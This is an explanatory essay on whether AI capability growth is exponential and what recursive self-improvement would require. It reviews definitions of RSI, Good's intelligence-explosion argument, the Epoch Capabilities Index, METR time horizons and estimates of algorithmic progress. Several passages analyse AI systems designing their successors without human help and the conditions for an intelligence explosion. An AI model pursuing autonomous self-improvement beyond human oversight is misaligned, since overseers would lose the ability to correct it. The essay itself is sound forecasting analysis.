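# Can AI progress stay exponential, and what would recursive self-improvement require?

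## What exponential growth and recursive self-improvement mean

Since late 2022, progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has centred on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much more capable model, in March 2023. These two large steps could have been the early part of a sustained exponential, with further steps of similar proportion each year, or a single burst, in which a new method yields its easy gains and then progress levels off.

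Writers still disagree about whether AI progress is exponential or follows S-curves, which climb fast and then flatten. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark present steep trends in what AI can do. They acknowledge that these may turn out to be S-curves but think it unlikely. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert instead describes separate surges, first from very large models in 2023 and then, by 2025, from "reasoning" models that use extra computation on each answer. He writes that "the bottom of every sigmoid [S-curve] feels like an exponential".

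AI systems now also write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, which complicates the dispute. If AI helps people make better AI, and the better AI helps more, progress might reinforce itself. This is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), though people use the term to mean several different things.

### Three kinds of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in each period of equal length. Growth is sub-exponential when that proportion shrinks over time, even if the quantity keeps rising, and super-exponential when the proportion increases.

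| Growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Yearly rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-exponential | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 50%, 33%, 25% |
| Exponential | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Super-exponential | 100 | 150 | 240 | 408 | 50%, 60%, 70% |

After one year the lines are identical. After two, the exponential is at 225 and the super-exponential is at 240. Noisy measurements could easily hide that gap, so a short record will often fit more than one kind of growth.

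The word "accelerating" is ambiguous here. The exponential line adds 50 in its first year, 75 in its second and about 113 in its third, so it speeds up in absolute terms even though its growth rate stays constant. In debates about self-improvement, acceleration normally means that the growth rate itself rises.

Exponential growth isn't necessarily fast. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that something growing by 2% a year needs almost 350 years to become a thousand times larger, while something that doubles every two years needs twenty. He also warns against extrapolating growth, using world population as an example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026. The growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around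 11 billion by 2100.

### The yardsticks and the inputs

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is one measure of AI progress. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, much as a decathlon combines ten events into one total so that a sprinter can be compared with a thrower.

A model's time horizon, a measure from the evaluation non-profit METR, is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If an apprentice plumber working alone succeeds half the time at jobs that take a master an hour, the apprentice's time horizon is one hour, however long the apprentice takes. Anthropic puts the time horizon for software tasks at about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

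Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the measure. If each year's models scored ten ECI points higher and had twice the time horizon of the previous year's, progress would be linear in ECI and exponential in time horizon. Thorstad cites measurements in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields where exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. But each 400 points of chess rating multiply a player's odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* (2010) that if an argument for explosive growth works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. Anyone making a claim about the shape of AI progress therefore needs to name the scale and explain why it matters.

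Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, so it doubles when researchers find a way to reach the same capability with half the calculation. Effective compute combines these two inputs by multiplying them. If training compute is a car's fuel and algorithmic efficiency is the distance the car covers per litre, effective compute is the total distance travelled. Tripling the fuel and doubling the distance per litre makes the journey six times as long.

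In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a simple measure of algorithmic efficiency, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. They add that a fuller account would also consider what models can do beyond predicting text and whether the savings depend on the scale of training.

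An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Suppose a restaurant hires 1% more cooks but buys no new stoves. Because the cooks spend some of their time waiting for a burner, the restaurant serves only 0.3% more dinners, so the elasticity of dinners with respect to cooks is 0.3.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the terms that writers have used for these ideas since 1965. Most appeared once and were not used again. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that lasted, but its meaning changed over time.

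Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), used it in 2007 for a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. Simon Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, argues that in 2008 Yudkowsky still meant one AI rewriting the algorithms it runs on. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls this "hard" RSI, and uses "easy" RSI for a laboratory in which AI researchers design a separate, better model. Most of the argument in 2026 is about the easy version. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, fairly asks what the "self" is in this case. The thing that improves is a line of models, and each model depends on its predecessors, human staff and a large stock of chips.

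Within the easy version, definitions differ on how much the AI must contribute. In a research note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham observe that people agree only that recursive self-improvement involves some feedback from what models can do to how models get better.

The loosest definition of recursive self-improvement counts any such feedback. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used the term this way in May, when it reported Anthropic's "early signs" that AI was speeding up AI research. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, calls this weak recursion in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, meaning that a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. He gives the examples of Iron Age smiths, who needed iron to make more iron, and railways, which carried the rails for the next stretch of line. By this standard AI has been improving itself for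 years, as has nearly every other technology. Ball still counts weak recursion among the strongest forces in the history of technology.

A more demanding definition requires feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth. In Lambert's version, the loop must be closed, so that models keep producing better models; each model must bring a bigger improvement than the last; and the process must not lose efficiency as it runs. He accepts that models have become central to AI development but expects friction to break these conditions, so he prefers the term "lossy self-improvement".

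Favaro and Clark use RSI to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and they write that "we are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios had applied the same term to early signs at the same company. Ball calls the autonomous case "strong recursion" and says that, as far as he knows, it has never happened. He remarks that even people don't do it, because each generation teaches the next but parents do not design better brains for their children.

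The second definition is about the speed of progress and the third is about who does the work, so the three don't form a scale from mild to strong. A laboratory with no human researchers could make slower progress every year. Progress could also speed up at a laboratory whose human staff choose every research direction, if its AI tools improved fast enough.

Autonomy also comes in degrees. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts their methods by who or what checks the improvement. In some, a person reviews each change. In others, an automatic signal, such as a suite of software tests, checks the changes and people audit the results. In a fully closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes. Nearly all the papers fall in the second group. The survey calls RSI "open-ended" only if the system can also rewrite the standard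 it is judged by, rather than improving against a fixed outside standard.

These differences affect how people interpret the evidence. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The report alarmed some people in AI safety. Ball guessed that mostly human researchers had specified the tasks, and he classified the result as weak recursion.

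### Self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, ask whether AI shows self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up even when outside inputs such as staff and computing power stop growing. They chose not to use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term.

The condition about outside inputs matters because a company that doubles its stock of chips every year may well see faster progress without any feedback from AI. One could test whether the acceleration sustains itself by holding headcount and chips fixed and watching the growth rate. If the rate falls, the acceleration depended on buying more inputs. If it holds steady, growth is exponential, and if it rises, AI is driving the increase. Nobody will run this experiment on a leading AI company, so economists have to infer the answer from elasticities.

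Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable when AI can, on its own and at equal cost, match or exceed the technological improvements human researchers make. Even then, companies might keep their researchers because of regulation or slow organisational change. If companies did automate all their research, progress could still slow as the problems got harder.

In the strict sense, an intelligence explosion means that AI capabilities become infinite in finite time. This requires far more than acceleration. Growth that rises from 50% a year to 51% and then 52% is accelerating, but it could continue that way forever without the quantity becoming infinite on any particular date. Thorstad takes an example of explosive growth from a 2014 model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In that model, intelligence takes seven and a half months to double for the first time, has multiplied by a thousand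 shortly before the end of month 18, and approaches infinity as that month ends. Chalmers concedes that physics probably rules out a literal explosion, and many writers use the term loosely for any very rapid rise.

Self-sustaining acceleration need not last, either. The elasticities can change as AI improves, and this may produce a growth spurt, a temporary acceleration that ends when the part AI improves reaches its limit or when another part begins to limit progress.

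### Good's inference and the premise it lacks

The idea that machine intelligence would improve itself goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, the machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

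The argument is sound up to the last step. Even if each machine can build a better one, the improvements may shrink. Chalmers gives a sequence in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this sequence builds a better one, as Good said, but the combined gain never exceeds about 21%.

Good's argument also requires that each improvement not make the next one too much harder. Chalmers calls his version of this premise the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He writes that the thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if returns diminish, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers.

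The pace of growth depends on how long each generation takes as well as how much it improves. Suppose the premise holds and every machine designs a successor that is 10% better. If each generation takes the same time, growth is exponential. If each machine also thinks twice as fast as its predecessor, and so needs half the time, the generations take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. Chalmers calls this increase in speed a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of the growth in intelligence. If instead each improvement takes twice as long to find as the one before, growth is slower than exponential, even though each machine is still 10% better than its maker.

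Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument itself, but he thinks the premise is plausible. He argues that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, citing the gap between Turing, who helped create the computer, and an average person, who would not have. Thorstad considers this weak evidence because it is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also thinks it conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

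Broader evidence supports Thorstad. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving on schedule only because companies added more people and money. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems that remain, so having machines do the research will not remove it.

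This argument is convincing enough to make Good's "unquestionably" untenable, but it does not show that an explosion, or a self-sustaining acceleration, cannot happen. A better AI model may also be a better AI researcher, whereas a new drug does not make the next pharmacologist any more capable. If each advance improves the ability to do research, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether that ability grows faster than the remaining problems get harder, which has to be measured.

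## Whether progress since 2022 has been steady or has come in bursts

Most of the debate about the pace of AI progress relies on two measures that can compare weak and strong models over several years, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Both rose faster after early 2024 than before it. It is much less clear whether this was a single lasting increase in pace, a temporary burst or the start of a continuing acceleration, because few models set records and the answer depends on the dates and scale chosen.

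### How Epoch builds the ECI

A single benchmark can't show a long trend. Weak models score near zero on it and strong models near 100%, and in between the score traces an S-curve even if the models are improving steadily. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. They give each model a capability C, give each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

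score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the actual results, which in the original paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on the same scale, because other models were tested on both benchmarks. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so it does not build in a smooth trend.

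The equation does not fix the scale's zero or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if you add ten to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so an ECI point is one-twentieth of the distance between those two models. Percentage increases on such a scale are therefore not meaningful. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the score rose by 19% in ECI points and by 66% in the units Ho and colleagues used.

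A single capability score also doesn't show how a model's performance varies by type of task. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their scores predicted, and worse on one that involves images.

### A stall, a burst and a trend in the same record

The table uses Epoch AI's September 2026 edition of the series, plus the score of 167 that Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later that month. Older scores change slightly each time Epoch refits the series. An earlier edition scored GPT-4 at 125.8 and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, at 142.3.

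| Stretch | Best score | Gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 126.2 to 126.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus to o1 (December 2024) | 126.5 to 142.7 | 16.2 | 20 |
| o1 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 142.7 to 150.0 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 150.0 to 167 | 17 | 16 |
| Whole period | 126.2 to 167 | 40.8 | 12 |

The apparent rate of progress depends on the period measured. There was almost no progress in the year to February 2024, but by December the rate was 20 points a year. The average from the first model to the last was 12 points a year.

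The stall depends partly on the chosen start date. GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022, so starting one model earlier shows a gain of about four points a year. Scores from that period are also imprecise, with a 90% range of 121 to 130 for GPT-4 and 122 to 129 for Claude 3 Opus. The real gain between them could have been several points, or negative.

A smaller version of this happened in 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro set a record of 161.7 in April, Claude Fable 5 raised it to 162.5 in June, and no model had beaten that by mid-August. Epoch had fitted a straight line to the record-setting reasoning models, and extending it to 3 September gave 165.3, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 was well within that range. One good prediction doesn't prove that the line is right, but it does show that a few months with little change in the record are weak evidence of a slowdown.

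### Did the pace change in 2024?

Epoch AI tested whether the pace of AI progress changed between December 2021 and December 2025. From 149 models in that period, it selected the 17 that set a new best score and fitted their scores first with one straight line, then with two lines that meet at a bend. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

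Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have more freedom to follow the points, so Epoch applied two standard criteria that penalise the extra freedom. Both favoured the bend, one by odds of about six to one. When Epoch resampled the data at random 2,000 times, the bent line fit better after the penalty in 90% of the samples on one criterion and about 80% on the other. This is good evidence that progress sped up, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Its 90% range runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

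There is some reason to discount even the first conclusion. Ho and colleagues had found almost the same acceleration, by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just below their threshold of 2. When they ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations that other evidence can then confirm.

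Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies a more demanding test by comparing how well different curves predict later data. Epoch took the data up to a cut-off date and fitted eight curves to it, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. It checked each curve against the following months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the process. It did this for the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

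On the first three measures, the best predictor was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that bend steadily upward did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data don't show whether the pace changed once or is still gradually increasing. This matters for forecasting because the pace would stay constant after a single change but keep rising if the change is continuing.

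WeirdML showed no acceleration. Its rules allow a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on, and its data from before reasoning models cover only about a year. Epoch adds that the three measures that did accelerate draw heavily on programming and mathematics tasks, where software can check answers automatically. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because all three could reflect the same burst of progress on the same kind of task.

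Reasoning models could have caused the change even though it is dated to April 2024 and OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, that September. Epoch's September 2026 figures suggest why the dates differ. The record rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 among reasoning models, and the reasoning trend line was already almost five points higher on the day o1-mini came out. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. A fit that forces its two lines to meet can't include a sudden jump, so it would tend to put the bend months too early.

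### How METR measures the time horizon

METR has each model attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, six times each. For most of the tasks, it has also paid skilled people to do the work and timed them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then fits an S-shaped curve like σ, but sloping downward, so that the model's chance of success falls as the human working time rises. The model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%.

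A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes on METR's original task set. It always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated how quickly the horizon doubles.

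| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the first row combines old and new results. Growth is faster in windows that start later, which agrees with the ECI. But the choice of tasks also affects the measured growth. With the new set of tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the line between them steeper, although the models had not changed.

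Estimates made months apart can differ widely. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. Five months later, using more models and different tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the whole period since the start of 2024.

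The apparent pace of progress also depends on the success rate used to measure it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's values as of October 2026. Between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 50% horizon rose from 4.9 hours to 12, and the 80% horizon rose from 49 minutes to 70. At those rates, the 50% horizon would double in about 56 days and the 80% horizon in about 140. Two models can't establish a trend, but many people treated the 12-hour figure as proof that the pace had changed.

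The figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The curve for Claude Opus 4.6 is so flat that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by only about a third. If the model had succeeded on 55% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, the same slope would put its horizon at about 17 hours. A few lucky or unlucky runs on long tasks could make that difference. Modelling choices also affect the estimate. METR (2026) found that capping task length at eight hours lowers 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

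The method has few tasks near the top of its range. Only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. The longest takes about 30 hours. If a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate would drop to 50%, so METR has to estimate the horizon by extending the curve beyond the data. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

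### Straight lines and exponentials

Since September 2024 the best ECI score has followed a straight line, while METR describes the growth of the time horizon as exponential. To relate the two scales, Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with the logarithm of METR's time horizons, fitting the relation on about 60% of the models and checking it on the others. The scores accounted for 85% of the variation. Their formula is

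time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

Converted to the ECI, it implies that the time horizon doubles for about every 4.5 points gained. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months and grow roughly ninefold in a year, so a linear rise in the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon describe the same progress.

Time horizon has the advantage of a real unit: two hours is twice one hour, whereas an ECI score of 150 doesn't represent 20% more of anything than a score of 125. But doublings of the time horizon are not necessarily equally hard. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reports that many people expect the time horizon to eventually grow faster than exponentially, because a system that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage several months. If that is right, modest, steady gains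 in skill could send the time horizon towards infinity.

A reader of Todd's piece objected that a junior developer who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily guide a project of a million lines of code for years. The objection is reasonable, because long projects require judgement that short ones don't, but it relies on an analogy with human careers.

Changing the scale can make a gradual acceleration look steady, but it can't hide a sudden change of pace. For example, if the ECI starts rising twice as fast, Ho and colleagues' formula implies that the growth rate of the time horizon doubles too. A sharp break in 2024 would therefore be more informative than any claim about the general shape of the curve, but the data can't show that the break was sharp.

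### Newer readings, and what release dates leave out

METR published new measurements in November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

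Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, he argues that the horizon on real research work is much shorter than METR's chart suggests. He writes that the horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend predicts. Four months at one company is a short record, and he makes little use of data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail. Still, his argument fits the pattern in METR's update and in WeirdML, where growth is steepest on tasks that software can check. Nobody has shown an equally steep trend for other tasks.

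All these series date a model by its release, but companies finish models well before the public sees them. Suppose a company completes models in months 0, 4 and 8, each scoring five points higher than the last, and releases them after delays of one, five and two months. The releases then fall in months 1, 9 and 10. The public sees no improvement for eight months and then two five-point gains a month apart, even though the company progressed at a steady rate.

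More frequent releases can produce a similar illusion. If a company starts releasing models every two months instead of every ten, its public results lag less behind its internal progress. While that lag shrinks, the public results improve faster than the technology does. The first two record-setting models in the table came eleven months apart, but from September 2024 to June 2026 a new record came about every seven and a half weeks. Epoch checked for this effect in its comparison of eight curves by spreading each gain evenly over the days between releases, and still found an acceleration. More frequent releases are therefore unlikely to explain all of the 2024 change.

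It could account for shorter bursts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Mythos amounted to about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought the most plausible explanation was a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute. Outside estimates put Mythos at around 161 on Epoch's index, within the range of the existing trend.

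Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that later evidence has made this view outdated. He accepts that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but writes that this explanation no longer works once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. His source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. His point about unreleased models holds regardless, because results from public models can fail to show an acceleration for months. They can also suggest one that never took place.

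### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

The separate surges Lambert describes, first from very large models and then from reasoning, would not rule out steady exponential growth. If a training method makes models four times as capable over two years, on some suitable scale, and then yields no further gains, its contribution follows an S-curve. But if an equally good method arrives every two years, capability still doubles every year on average. Growth looks smooth when the methods overlap and plateaus when the next one comes late.

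New methods can sustain exponential growth at a constant rate if each brings the same proportional gain, and so adds more than the last, or if they arrive more and more often. If each method added the same fixed amount at a steady pace, growth would be sub-exponential. Past successes in replacing one method with another are some reason to expect another, but there have been very few in the history of large language models.

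In the ECI record, non-reasoning models were still improving when reasoning models overtook them. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 and the last model that Epoch counts as non-reasoning, scored 137.6, about two points above the trend line for such models. o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier, scored 142.7. This looks more like a faster method arriving alongside a slower one than like one S-curve ending and another beginning.

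### Would an approaching ceiling be visible?

The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, argues that progress will slow. It attributes the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Companies used little of it at first, then scaled it up quickly. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the training budget, a company can multiply that share by ten and then nearly by ten again. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The post therefore predicts that the doubling time will return from about three and a half months to seven in 2026 or 2027.

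Time horizons would still grow exponentially after such a slowdown, doubling every seven months. Two years at the faster pace would leave them about ten times longer than the old trend would have.

Some readers of the post thought the slowdown had already started. One said that the 80% horizon seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, climb steeply while reinforcement learning scaled up, and return to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The ECI doesn't support this view, since its best score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, slightly faster than the trend since September 2024. The 50% time horizon can't show whether progress slowed, because the strongest models were too capable for the January task set to measure reliably.

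METR's reply to those who would fit an S-curve is that the time horizon has shown no sign of slowing. It adds that the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. The standard S-curve shows how serious the problem is. If y is the present level, K the ceiling and r the initial growth rate, then

growth rate = r(1 − y/K).

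On this curve, growth is 1% slower than at the start when it reaches 1% of the ceiling, and 10% slower at 10%, where a doubling time of 4 months has become about 4.4. METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, with a range of 107 to 161 days, so a change from 4 months to 4.4 would be too small to detect. Yet the growth rate would fall to half its original value only about 13 months after the 10% point.

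An S-curve with a distant ceiling fits the data as well as an exponential does, because the two are practically the same curve over the years observed, so METR goes too far in calling the S-curve a poor fit. The lack of a visible slowdown does count against a ceiling within about two doublings (eight months at the recent pace), because a ceiling that close would already have slowed growth by a quarter.

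## What the growth has been built on, and whether the inputs can keep growing

Past capability data would not reveal a ceiling several doublings away, but the inputs behind the growth may indicate how long it can continue. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is limited by money, chips and electricity, while algorithmic efficiency improves through research. Either input could slow down while the other kept growing.

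### Training compute

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown fourfold to fivefold a year since 2010. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. At 4.5-fold a year, compute doubles every five and a half months and grows about 1,800-fold in five years.

The record of training compute is much less reliable after 2024, because companies do not publish figures for their closed models, including those of 2026. The model trained with the most compute also does not always perform best. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks.

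Outsiders have to estimate training compute from indirect signs. Todd notes that Anthropic's Mythos costs about five times more to use, which suggests that it is about five times larger. Even if that is right, its training compute could fall within a wide range, because compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) multiplied by the amount of training text. A model five times larger needs five times the compute if it trains on the same amount of text, and 25 times if the text grows in proportion.

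### Algorithmic efficiency is what compute doesn't explain

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they work out how much of a capability gain the extra compute explains and attribute the rest to algorithms. Economists measure productivity the same way, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't explain. Suppose a new model uses twice the compute of an old one and reaches a score that would have taken six times the old model's compute with the old methods. The extra compute accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of three is the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

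This remainder includes more than better algorithms. Cleaner training text raises it, and so does training a model on a larger model's output. It also rises if a company tunes its model to a benchmark, or if outsiders underestimate how much compute the company used.

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next piece of text in Wikipedia articles and another standard collection. In simplified notation, they assumed that

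prediction error = a/(N·e^(nt))^α + b/(D·e^(dt))^β.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is time in years. If n and d were zero, this would be an ordinary scaling law, in which the error falls as the model and its training text grow. A positive n means that later models need fewer parameters to reach the same error, and a positive d means that they need less training text. Because training compute is proportional to N times D, algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate n + d. The values that best fit the data imply that the compute needed for a given error halves every 8.4 months, so efficiency grows about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to three.

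At this rate, algorithms would have produced a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, while compute grew a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute would account for slightly less than two-thirds of the total. But nobody has observed a 22,000-fold saving between two actual models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations one by one on small models and added estimates for the others. Together, these explained less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest seems to appear only in large models.

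Later studies replaced text prediction with broader measures of capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used METR's time horizon in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They first isolated the effect of compute by comparing small and large models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family share nearly all their algorithms. Within a family, 1% more training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45%. They then subtracted the part that growth in compute would explain from the growth in time horizons across METR's models. Ho and colleagues made a similar estimate from their capability scores in the paper behind the ECI.

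Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 study and the ECI paper, reviews this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He gives his best guess for the whole training process, including the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training on text, but warns that he might guess differently on another day.

The highest figure is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. The paper tracks the least compute any model has yet needed to reach a given score, and measures how fast that minimum falls.

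| Estimate | Growth per year | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | Compute needed to predict text equally well, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 2 to 37 | Compute needed for the same time horizon |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 | Compute needed for the same score across many benchmarks |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 | Judgement covering all stages of training |
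| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | none given | Lowest compute yet for a score, 2023–2025 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some cover 95% of the probability and others 80%. The first range comes from a later recalculation with newer data, which made it much wider than in the original paper.

Differences in method explain much of the spread between the estimates. Ho and colleagues got a factor of six a year from their main approach, ten from direct comparisons between models and twenty from a simpler regression. MIRI's 16 and 60 both come from the same set of trend lines, one for each level of capability. The 16 is the median of those trends, and the 60 is an average that uses the analyst's own weights. The analyst expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

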